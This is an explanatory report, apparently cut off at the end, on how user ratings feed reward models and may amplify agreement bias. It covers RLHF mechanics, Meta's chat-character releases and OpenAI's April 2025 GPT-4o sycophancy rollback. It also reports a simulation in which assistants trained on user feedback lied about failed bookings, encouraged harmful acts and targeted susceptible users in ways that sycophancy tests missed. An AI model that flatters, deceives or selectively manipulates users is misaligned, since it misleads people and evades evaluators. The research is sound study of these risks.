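# How feedback loops in user preference data shape the views encoded in reward models

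## What a reward model is and how user ratings reach it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model that has learned to continue text. Its developer then trains it to give answers that people like, which takes far more ratings than people could provide. So the developer collects a limited number of human judgments, trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and uses it to rate everything else. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for answers that people would probably prefer. Engineers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and they call the assistant model the policy.

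Once an assistant is in public use, its users also rate the answers it writes, either with a thumbs up or down or by staying in the conversation. If the developer uses these ratings to train the next reward model, they help shape the next assistant, whose answers users then rate. A political or moral tilt in the ratings could grow or fade as this loop repeats.

### From comparisons to scores

To build a reward model, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, engineers usually take an existing language model and add a small output layer that produces a single score. The training examples are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person chose. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, links the scores to the choices. If r(y) is the score of answer y, then

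P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If one answer scores 2 and the other 1, the difference is 1, and the formula gives the first answer a 73 percent chance of winning. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73 percent, so only the difference between scores matters.

Training applies a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the higher-scored answer and 1.31 if not. Over many raters, the average penalty is smallest when the predicted share matches the real one. If 73 of 100 raters prefer y, the fitted score gap is about 1; if 60 do, it is about 0.4. The 27 who disagreed affect the result only by making the gap somewhat smaller. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement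 Learning and Human Feedback*, objected early on that the method reduces many people's desires to a single function, and warned of complicated feedback once developers tune popular models on their users' experience.

### From scores to an assistant

The developer next trains the policy to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started as (the base policy). This problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write in the form

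π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the trained policy answers prompt x with y. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A larger β means stronger optimization. (Many other papers attach β to the penalty, so there a larger value means weaker optimization.)

If the two answers from before have a score gap of 1 and the base policy writes them equally often, then at β = 1 the trained policy writes the favored answer 73 percent of the time, the same split as among the raters. At β = 3 it writes that answer 95 percent of the time, even though about a quarter of the raters preferred the other one. The formula describes an optimum that real training algorithms approximate. In best-of-N sampling, a cruder method, the policy writes N candidates and the one with the highest score is kept. Raising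 N has roughly the same effect as raising β.

Developers seldom rely on one reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mix of signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and says their relative weights shape the model's behavior. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then added a reward for pleasing users at 0.1 or 0.3. The effect of a tilt in user ratings therefore depends partly on the other rewards and their weights.

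### Who gives the ratings, and in what form

Most of the classic preference data come from paid annotators. They read two answers side by side, follow written guidelines, and mark their preference on a scale of five or eight steps, which the developer commonly reduces to a winner and a loser. Developers want comparisons of answers from their current family of models because, as Lambert reports, these train the next version better than comparisons of other models' answers. So even paid annotators mostly judge what the current assistant tends to write.

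Users give two kinds of explicit ratings. Sometimes the product shows two answers and asks which is better, which yields a pair just like an annotator's. More often it shows a single answer with a thumb or a heart beside it. The Bradley-Terry formula requires two answers to compare, so Han and colleagues instead trained a classifier on a million responses from the Meta AI chatbot to predict whether a response would receive a heart. Since users put hearts on only about 0.1 percent of messages, the team raised the share of hearted responses in the training set to 10 percent. Hearts clustered in companionship chats, recommendations and personal writing, and users often left one when ending a conversation warmly. When the team optimized too strongly for this reward, the assistant began ending its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The classifier had learned what correlates with hearts,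 which includes farewells whether or not they improve the answer.

Implicit signals are things users do without meaning to rate anything, such as copying an answer, asking for another attempt, or continuing the conversation. In an early example, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) trained one reward model to predict whether the conversation would continue, another to predict that the user would not retry the message, and a third to predict both. After thirty days, retention of new users was 12, 25 and 30 percent higher, respectively, than with no reward model.

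Newer systems read the user's next message instead. *WildReward* (2026) has a language model grade that message on a scale, so that an enthusiastic follow-up question counts in the answer's favor while a bare "next question" is neutral. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) applies a similar judge to programmers' replies to a coding assistant, round by round. Nearly every follow-up message can be read for sentiment, whereas explicit ratings are rare. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), 372 users of a coding assistant produced about 36,000 turns and gave a thumbs up or down on about 200 of them. But follow-up messages are a noisy signal. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that training on the content of such feedback helped on short test questions but not on longer, harder ones. On contested subjects the messages are also ambiguous, because a user who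 keeps writing may be pleased or may be arguing.

User ratings can enter training in more than one way. The most direct is to train a separate reward model on them, as Meta did with hearts. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious approach for the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward comes from annotators' comparisons, because the team found user signals noisy even after heavy filtering. The team kept two of the five user signals it tried, a thumbs-up and a reply within ten minutes, and used them to select training examples.

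Ratings can also affect which model a company releases. Before a launch, OpenAI tests a candidate model on a small group of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Han and colleagues propose using predictions of how often users will give a model's responses a heart as one check on releases. Across ten models, these predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which live users gave hearts. A company could therefore keep user ratings out of the reward model and still repeatedly release the assistant that users rate highest. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company uses ratings to train the reward model or to choose between releases, although OpenAI disclosed that thumbs data had entered the reward for the April 2025 GPT-4o update, which it withdrew within days because the model flattered users.

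### What it means for a reward model to hold a view

A reward model only scores answers, so saying it "holds a view" is a claim about its scores. It holds a view if it scores answers on one side of an issue higher than opposing answers that match them in length, tone and accuracy, and keeps doing so when the wording changes. A policy trained on that model will drift toward the favored side. If the answers weren't matched, the higher score might only reflect a more polite tone.

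Such a gap can come from a fixed lean, a tendency to score one side higher whoever is asking, and from an agreement bias, a tendency to score an answer higher because it agrees with the view the user has expressed. Suppose the issue is whether to ban cars from a city center, and the pro-ban answer scores 1.4 higher than its rival when the user favors a ban but 0.2 lower when the user opposes one. The fixed lean towards a ban is half the sum of the two gaps (1.4 and −0.2), or 0.6. The agreement bias is half their difference, or 0.8. A tester has to pose as both a supporter and an opponent to separate the two tendencies, because the model would look strongly pro-ban if tested only as a supporter and slightly anti-ban if tested only as an opponent.

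The fixes also have different effects. Removing the agreement bias from this model leaves a gap of 0.6 in favor of the ban for both users, so the opponent's side, which was slightly ahead, is now clearly behind. Removing the lean instead puts each user's own side ahead by 0.8.

Gathering more ratings from the neglected side, the obvious treatment for a lean, may do nothing for agreement bias. Shapira and colleagues describe this bias as "not a global tilt toward any particular side of a debate", and a reward model can learn it from data that cover both sides. Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses the user's mistaken belief. It needs a reliable detector of agreement, and they apply it only where the user is wrong about a fact, which has no clear equivalent in a dispute about values. Their test was also limited to factual errors. For each question containing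 a user's error, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The test cannot detect a fixed lean because quiz questions have no political sides.

Research on assistants shows that a single test can be badly misleading, though reward models need their own measurements. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put American survey questions to six leading models and compared the answers with those of Democrats and Republicans. Under the usual neutral prompt, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 most partisan questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to 14 to 43 percent.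 When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85 to 93 percent, perhaps partly because it had little room to rise.

The neutral prompt was less neutral than it looked. When asked what the unnamed questioner wanted to hear, the models picked the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time. Averaging the two partisan conditions would put their rate of Democratic answers between 50 and 68 percent, a smaller lean than the neutral prompt suggests.

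Adding a lean and an agreement bias gives only a first approximation, though, because the two interact. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) varied the user's stance across six topics and found that, except on AI adoption, the model gave way to users only in the direction of its own lean and resisted them in the other direction. Törnberg and Schimmel found nearly the reverse, with the largest movement against the lean. The results may differ because the first study tested stances built into ordinary requests, while the second tested a declared party identity on survey questions. A reward model's score gap for one kind of user is therefore a poor guide to its gap for another.

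### The loop, and what it can change

In each round of the loop, the current policy writes answers, and users see only those. Because of this filtered exposure, the answers people rate may already suit their views. What they read may also affect what they believe. Some users leave a rating. The developer fits a reward model to the ratings, perhaps along with annotators' comparisons, and trains a new policy against it. The new policy then writes the answers that users see next.

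Meta's chat characters went through this cycle repeatedly. Nie and colleagues report 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. Later rounds used new user traffic. Seven of the eight post-launch versions raised engagement in week-long trials. Nobody measured whether the characters' opinions, or their users', changed.

Researchers first encountered this kind of loop in recommender systems, the software that picks videos or news stories for each visitor. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) separated two effects that are often confused. They use "filter bubble" for the system's selection of what to show and "echo chamber" for the change in a user's own interest through repeated exposure. They proved that if exposure reinforces interest in the way they assume, a user's interest in an item moves to an extreme when the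 system keeps showing it. This happens even if the system selects items at random, though more slowly. The proof does not establish whether real users' interests respond to exposure in this way.

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by what a system's decisions change. In the "ML model" loop, the decisions determine which data the system later trains on. In the "individual" loop they change the person, and in the "sampling" loop they change who keeps using the system. Of the two remaining types, one changes what the system observes about a person and the other changes the outcome it records.

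Simulations of an invented video platform tested each type of feedback loop. In the sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left and newcomers resembled those who stayed, so one group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. In the individual loop, opinions polarized. But in a third simulation, repeated feedback corrected an initial error in measuring one group's interests, so a feedback loop does not always make a bias worse.

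All three of the main loops could produce the same pattern in ratings of political answers. If approval of answers on one side rises from one version to the next, the policy may have stopped writing good answers for the other side, users may have changed their minds, or users who disagreed may have quit. Propensity methods, which weight ratings by how likely each answer was to be shown and rated, address the first possibility but cannot reverse a change in users' opinions.

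Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers for remedies tested over repeated rounds of retraining and found 24, 22 of which concerned recommenders. So most of what engineers know about breaking feedback loops comes from recommenders, which differ from assistants in two respects.

The first is that a recommender chooses among items that already exist, whereas an assistant writes its answer. If the recommender passes over a story, an engineer can still show it to people later to find out how they rate it. A reply arguing the other side does not exist until some policy produces it, and by the exponential formula a strongly optimized policy may almost never do so.

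The second difference is that a recommender tailors its choices to each user, while an assistant usually has one reward model for everybody. The reward model in Meta's system takes the character's instructions and the conversation so far as input, but not the user's identity. Ratings from the most frequent raters therefore shift the scores for people who have never rated a response. Two users of a recommender can drift apart because each has their own feed, but a fixed bias in a shared reward model affects both. The shared model can still treat users differently based on what the conversation reveals about them, which is how agreement bias works.

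## Which answers get rated in deployed assistants, and by whom

An answer passes through several filters before anyone's opinion of it can reach a reward model. A person has to choose the assistant and ask it something, the current policy has to write that answer and not another, and the person has to bother to rate it. Once somebody has asked, the propensity of answer y is a product:

propensity(y) = π(y | x, h) · P(user rates y | x, h)

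Here x is the prompt, and h is everything else in the policy's input, such as the earlier conversation and stored facts about the user. The developer owns the policy, so it can compute π. The probability of a rating is harder to estimate, because it may depend on whether the answer pleased the user, and the developer never learns what users who didn't leave a rating thought. The formula excludes people who use a rival assistant or none.

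### What reaches the screen

The evidence is thinnest on which assistant people choose. In *Who's in Charge?*, an Anthropic and University of Toronto study of Claude conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) expect assistants with different personalities to attract different kinds of people. They give this as a reason their findings may not carry over to other products, but they did not measure it. If people chose assistants along political lines, each company's raters would be more uniform than the general public. Its reward model could then move toward their views even if all its users rated answers equally often. This could happen even with a product as large as ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, because all its ratings came from people who had chosen ChatGPT.

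The current policy determines which answers users can rate, and judgments of those answers seem to go out of date quickly. Nie and colleagues, who built Meta's chat characters, trained a reward model on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024. On logged conversations, it picked the preferred reply in 73 percent of September's comparisons but only 57 percent of October's. On live chats between annotators and characters, its accuracy fell from 61 percent to 50 percent, no better than guessing. Adding October's comparisons to the training data restored its accuracy on October's but barely improved it on November's. The prompts and some of the annotators' questions changed between batches along with the replies, so new versions of the policy may not explain the whole drop.

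The same team found a commercial reason to train on prompts from recent conversations. It trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. In a live trial, the copy trained on recent prompts produced 10.6 percent more engagement among active users. A company that wants such gains will keep learning from conversations that its own assistant has shaped.

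Earlier turns also affect later ones. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, so that using emojis could not raise a reply's score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute the rise to the policy copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. Opinions might carry over in the same way, with a reply that sides with the user making the next one more likely to do so, but the experiment covered only emojis.

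Stored memory extends this influence across conversations. OpenAI reported in May 2025 that memory had made flattery worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can also reflect more than the reply it is attached to. Sharma and colleagues treat these ratings in Claude's data as ratings of whole conversations, which can run to a hundred exchanges or more.

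### How often people rate

Published rating rates are low, and they use different denominators. *Reading Between the Lines* found thumbs ratings on 0.6 percent of turns and in 2 percent of conversations with Google's internal coding assistant. That is roughly one rating for every two users over nine weeks, in a sample that excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training from users' complaints, cites a figure of 1 to 3 percent for the share of users willing to give explicit feedback and adds that these users often hold extreme opinions, but it measured neither claim.

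Thumbs and follow-up messages also give opposite impressions of how satisfied people are. Users gave a thumbs-up in 79.8 percent of the 563,612 rated Claude interactions that Sharma and colleagues sampled from October 2024 to November 2025. In the Google logs, by contrast, a language model judged about 7 percent of turns to be negative in tone and 1 percent positive. In the 88,920 ChatGPT conversations that Wang and colleagues used, another model had labeled 12 percent dissatisfied and 5 percent satisfied. The products and users differ, but such a gap is to be expected because someone who wants a better answer has to complain to get it, while a contented user can just leave. Developers will therefore learn mostly about what pleases people from thumbs and what annoys them from messages.

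A high share of positive ratings does not show how many users like an answer. Suppose half of all users like it, and 2 percent of them click thumbs up, while 0.5 percent of the other half click thumbs down. Then 80 percent of the ratings are positive. The result would be the same if 80 percent of users liked the answer and everyone was equally likely to rate it. Statistical corrections for missing ratings have to overcome this problem, because the ratings alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

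The mix of ratings also changes over time. The monthly share of Claude's ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 72.8 percent in December 2024 to 83.7 percent in October 2025. Over roughly the same period, software development's share of rated conversations shrank, while the share about subjects such as mental health and personal relationships grew. Sharma and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the assistant fails less often at technical tasks, so fewer people have a failure to report. If that is right, progress in coding alone gives personal and value-laden conversations more weight in the ratings. But the study could not separate this effect from changes in who uses Claude, who rates it and how willing people are to confide in it.

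### Who the raters are

The companies publish almost nothing about who uses the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The best outside evidence is a small, early survey in *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024). It covered 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, when only about 15 percent of American adults had tried ChatGPT. Daily users were more likely than others to use the buttons, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to write comments, though both associations were modest. About a third of the 78 respondents who had never given feedback through the interface did not know that they could.

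More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 63 percent were men. The researchers found many of them on forums for AI enthusiasts and asked others about their feedback habits before inviting them, so the survey cannot show how common rating is or what raters as a whole are like. It does suggest that heavy users contribute more ratings, both because they see more answers and because they are more willing to rate them.

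Neither the survey nor the company figures record anyone's politics, so it is unknown whether conservatives or progressives rate more often or are quicker to mark down an answer they disagree with. Political complaints may be rare, at least in writing. Among the 152 respondents who had written comments, most wanted to improve the system's performance or report a fault, and concern about social or ethical problems was the least common of the motives listed. If only a few people rate answers on contested subjects, a small, determined group could account for much of what the reward model learns about those subjects.

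Developers may then discard some of the feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected corrections and complaints from logs of English conversations and had a language model decide which should apply to every user who asks the same question. It approved only 47.9 percent of them. For example, a user who receives a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has expressed a personal need, and the researchers don't want that to change everyone's recipe. A human checker agreed with 86 percent of the verdicts in a sample.

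Such a filter is sensible for recipes. It is less clear how it should handle a user's complaint that an answer about abortion is one-sided, since the complaint could identify a real fault or reflect the user's taste. The filter's instructions would determine which political complaints can reach training.

### Fifteen versions of Meta's chat characters

*CharacterFlywheel* is the fullest public account of a company running this feedback loop. Nie and colleagues describe 15 model versions from January 2024 to April 2025. The team tested the seven pre-launch versions on staff, contractors and small groups of users.

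Each cycle began with conversations from the live product. The team removed private and unsafe material, pruned near-duplicates and limited any single character to 3 percent of the sample to keep a few popular characters from dominating. After updating the main reward model with new comparisons from annotators, the team generated several replies to each real prompt and kept the highest-scoring one if it cleared a threshold. The team trained the new version on these examples, then used reinforcement learning against the main reward model.

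In the live trials, the old and new versions usually each got 10 percent of traffic. The team tracked "breadth", which is how regularly users engaged, and "depth", which is how much they engaged when they did. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5 percent and depth by 18.2 percent. Version 14 raised breadth by 8.8 percent and depth by 11.2 percent.

Over the 15 versions, the share of the characters' replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 percent, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25 percent to under 18, according to a language model's count. The team did not measure whether the characters also agreed with users more often.

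#### What the user signals actually predicted

Nie and colleagues decided that their models of user signals, such as thumbs-up, were unsuitable as a direct reward because of four biases.

- **Delayed feedback.** Users tend to skip the thumb when a character asks a clarifying question and to give it when the concrete answer arrives. A model of thumbs therefore prefers a long answer now to a useful question first.
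- **Flattering endings.** Thumbs-up cluster at the end of conversations, where compliments, thanks and good-nights are common. The same habit produced the affectionate farewells in Meta's earlier experiment with hearts.
- **Unequal ratios across uses.** The balance of positive and negative ratings differs greatly between, say, romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict thumbs fairly well by recognizing the kind of conversation, without judging the reply.
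- **Confounding by earlier turns.** If the user already sounded happy, a thumbs-up is more likely whatever the character says next. The models leaned too heavily on this earlier mood.

These biases would affect the policy differently. In the exponential formula for the trained policy, only score differences between answers to the same prompt matter. If every candidate reply in a romantic role-play gets the same bonus, the bonus cancels out, as does a bonus for the user's good mood. A bonus for flattering farewells does not cancel, because one reply may contain a farewell and another may not. Bonuses that differ between kinds of conversation can still do harm if a reply can change the kind of conversation, for instance by turning flirtatious. They can also matter when a team selects training examples by a fixed score threshold, since a bonus may lift a whole category of conversations above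 it.

The same reasoning applies to contested subjects. The reward would favor one side of a debate if users' approval depended on the position a reply took, but not if users simply gave more thumbs-up in conversations about climate policy than in conversations about tax. Nie and colleagues did not break their signals down to separate these two cases.

#### Version 12

Version 12 was the only clear failure after the public launch. Its breadth rose by only 0.05 percent, and its depth fell by 2.9 percent. There had been mixed warning signs beforehand in its win rates, which measure how often a reward model scores the new version's reply above the old version's on the same prompt. On user traffic, version 12 won 70.7 percent of the time, while successful versions had stayed between 50 and 65 percent. On internal traffic, it won only 43.7 percent of the time, so the reward model scored the old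 version higher more often.

Nie and colleagues interpreted this as overfitting. Training had pushed the policy toward replies unlike those the reward model had learned from, so its scores for them were no longer reliable. Emoji use had also jumped in versions 11 and 12, so the team changed its annotation guidelines and data to reduce it.

The team then decided to keep win rates below 65 percent, ideally at 60, and to treat a wide gap between the internal and user figures as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, and engagement rose again. That is encouraging, but the thresholds are based on one bad release among eight, and the team changed other things at the same time.

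The limits also do little against a bias that users and annotators share. If both groups prefer agreeable replies, both win rates will rise and no gap will appear between them. Small steps can also add up to a large change, even if each stays within its limit. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60 percent win rate corresponds to a score difference of about 0.4. Eight such steps in the same direction add up to 3.2, which means the last version would beat the first about 96 percent of the time.

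### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Version 12 lost engagement, so an ordinary live trial caught it. OpenAI's failure that same spring was more awkward, because users liked the model.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

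OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. In its first statement, a few days earlier, OpenAI had more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

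This is a credible account from people who could see the training data, but OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs reward, so the size of that reward's contribution is unknown. The mechanism OpenAI describes depends mainly on the rewards' relative weights, because a tilt toward agreement does more harm once other changes have diluted the reward that opposed it.

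The automated behavior tests looked good, but none of those required for launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users in the live trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, though they worried mostly about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favorable test and trial results and released the model.

The live trial was a poor check on the new reward because both included thumbs ratings. When a company trains a model to get approval and then tests whether it gets approval, a good result is not independent evidence that the answers are better.

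OpenAI afterwards promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavior problems block a release even when trial results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. Volunteers may spot problems that staff miss, but they are also self-selected, and probably even keener than the users who click the thumbs buttons. For training, the company said it would revise its feedback collection to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That could reduce flattery that people tire of, but it is less clear that it would reduce agreement about politics, which a user may go on enjoying for years.

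The episode is good evidence that approval ratings can help make an assistant more agreeable. It is unclear whether the ratings also moved the model toward one side of any issue, because OpenAI reported no measurement of the model's political or moral positions, and a model that flatters everyone might have no fixed lean.

### An earlier experiment with simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation how extreme the effects of such training could be, five months before the GPT-4o update. The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users and supply the ratings. After each round of conversations, they updated the assistant directly on the best- and worst-rated ones, without a separate reward model.

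Within a few rounds, the assistant had learned harmful behavior that earned rewards. When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through. When users in a therapy-like chat wanted to use drugs or turn violent, it encouraged them. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family learned similar behavior.

In the political setting, one of four, the simulated user's question revealed their opinion, and the assistant learned to endorse it, however extreme. The starting model already agreed with users a great deal, and training increased this agreement bias. The researchers did not test whether the assistant also began to favor one side when users gave no hint of their views. The result also can't show how real people rate political answers, because the researchers designed the simulated ratings to favor agreement.

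In the therapy setting, the researchers also varied how many users would reward harmful encouragement. When only 2 percent would, the assistant learned to recognize them from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else proper advice. When ratings come from a self-selected few, the effect on training depends on the share of ratings that such users supply. If they rated twice as often as others, 2 percent of users would supply about 4 percent of the ratings.

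Mixing safety data into the training set, up to 75 percent of the total, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved scores on public safety tests. Having another model discard harmful conversations before training helped more, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about the failure and began talking users out of the trip instead.

Standard tests for sycophancy often detected no change in the trained models, and they detected none when 2 percent of users were susceptible. This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's later promise to add such tests. They would probably have caught the April update, which openly flattered users in general. But an assistant that agrees strongly only with certain kinds of users could pass a test that averages over everyone or never imitates those users.

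Nobody has repeated this experiment on real users, and it would be wrong to do so for the harmful settings. The simulation shows that quite simple training can lead a policy to find and exploit a weakness in its ratings. The GPT-4o case and the Claude data provide more evidence about how common that weakness is among people who actually use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

### What laboratories said in 2026

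In Meta's March 2026 report, Nie and colleagues call the effective use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open research question. They rely on annotators, but users are still part of the feedback loop because the prompts come from users' conversations.

Giving up on user feedback would discard useful evidence, however. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, some of whom work at IBM Research, argued in September 2026 that feedback often contains information that automated judges miss. They had models revise answers from real conversations with and without seeing the user's complaint. Seeing it raised the share of cases in which the model fixed the problem from 70 to 89 percent for a larger model and from 26 to 53 percent for a small one. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, a language model acting as judge preferred that revision just 34 percent of the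 time for the larger model and 54 percent for the small one.

The figures for real conversations are uncertain because human checkers agreed only weakly with the automated verdicts on whether a problem had been fixed. But the larger advantage of feedback held up in a more controlled test, where the researchers planted the errors themselves. A developer who replaced users with an AI judge would avoid users' bias toward answers that agree with them, but might lose many valid corrections.

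The closest thing to a measurement of how users rate moral conversations comes from Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic. They looked for exchanges in which the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on their behalf or take over personal decisions. In a typical moral case, a user asks whether they were wrong in a quarrel, and Claude calls the partner "toxic" without asking what the user values. Even the most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than the overall average when the risk was moderate or severe, for all three types and in every subject area.

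These users had seen only one answer, so the data cannot show that they would have preferred it to a more careful one. They were also rating verdicts they had received themselves, and their ratings suggest that people like firm moral verdicts, often ones that support them. The study did not sort the verdicts by political or moral outlook.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to overstep, generated 32 answers to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the reward model to select among them. Selecting from more answers did not change the share of overstepping answers much. So this reward model did not show the strong preference for such answers that the raw thumbs ratings suggested, but it did not correct for that preference either.

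Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also missed some of the harm. Approval was well below average in conversations where users sent a message Claude had written for them and then regretted it, but above average in those where users came to accept a false belief. Users who don't realize a belief is false have no reason to rate the assistant down for it.

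## Whether an agreeable assistant hardens its users' views

Anthropic's figures show how people rated conversations in which Claude led them to a false belief, but nobody had measured those people's beliefs beforehand. To find out whether an agreeable assistant changes its users' views, researchers have to give some people an agreeable chatbot and others a different one, then compare the groups. Several teams have done this, mostly with paid volunteers and conversations lasting a few minutes.

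"Hardening" can mean that people's attitudes become more extreme, that they become more confident in an attitude that hasn't changed, or that they come to like answers that agree with them more. Any of these can happen without the others, and the difference matters because a reward model is trained on people's ratings, not their beliefs. If someone becomes surer of their view on gun control but rates answers exactly as before, the preference data doesn't change.

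If users' preference for agreement stays constant, it biases each round of ratings by the same amount, even if it is strong. Suppose users approve of 70 percent of the answers that agree with them and 50 percent of those that don't. Their ratings then favor agreement by 20 percentage points in every round. If weeks of agreeable answers move those rates to 75 and 45 percent, the gap grows to 30 points, and filtered exposure has changed the raters as well as the answers they see. If supporters and opponents of a view harden equally, the ratings will show a stronger agreement bias, but the fixed lean may not change. The lean is more likely to change if one side hardens more than the other.

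### More extreme attitudes

An early test, *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), studied 223 Americans who used a GPT-4 search assistant to research universal health care, student debt or funding for sanctuary cities. Depending on the group, the assistant favored the participant's side, stayed neutral or favored the other side. On average, people with the favorable assistant moved 0.27 points further toward their own side on a six-point scale, while those with the neutral one did not move. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Assignment to these two groups was also not fully random, because the researchers reused the neutral group from an earlier experiment.

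Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three larger experiments, with 3,285 people in total, for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to affirm participants' views on gun control in one group and to question them in another, and gave it no instructions in a third. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and three other issues: abortion, immigration and universal health care.

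Attitudes became more extreme after conversations with the affirming chatbots and less extreme after conversations with the questioning ones. But Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the chatbots without instructions had no effect. The experiments show that a chatbot can harden political attitudes when told to be sycophantic, but not that the standard models did so.

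Two trials from 2026 found no shift in users' views even when the chatbot was instructed to agree with them. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue they cared about and write down their position. A GPT-4.1 chatbot, posing as a member of one party or the other, then agreed or disagreed with them for up to four exchanges. No group's positions became more extreme or more moderate relative to those of the group that heard agreement from their own party.

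There were about 500 people in each group, so the trial could have detected a fairly small effect. But it measured extremity by asking participants how much they agreed with a summary of their own opinion, which they had just checked and approved. Many probably started near the top of the scale, with little room to move up. They had plenty of room to move down, but disagreement did not move them down either.

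The other trial, Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), was smaller. It had 200 people discuss content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, one was mildly sycophantic and one was strongly sycophantic. The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. With only about 50 people per version, a shift as small as the one in the search experiment could easily have gone undetected.

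Some of the largest effects concern people's judgments of their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real past quarrel with GPT-4o for eight rounds. One version of the model's instructions, which appear in their 2025 preprint, treated the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other treated them as the reverse.

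On a seven-point scale, people who had talked to the approving version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or make amends. In the two experiments where people imagined being in a quarrel and read a single reply, the effect on feeling in the right was larger, at 2.04 and 1.53 points.

The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval. The approving chatbot may have hardened people's views by making them more self-righteous, the disapproving one may have simply made them more self-critical, or both may have happened.

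### Conversations that moved people back

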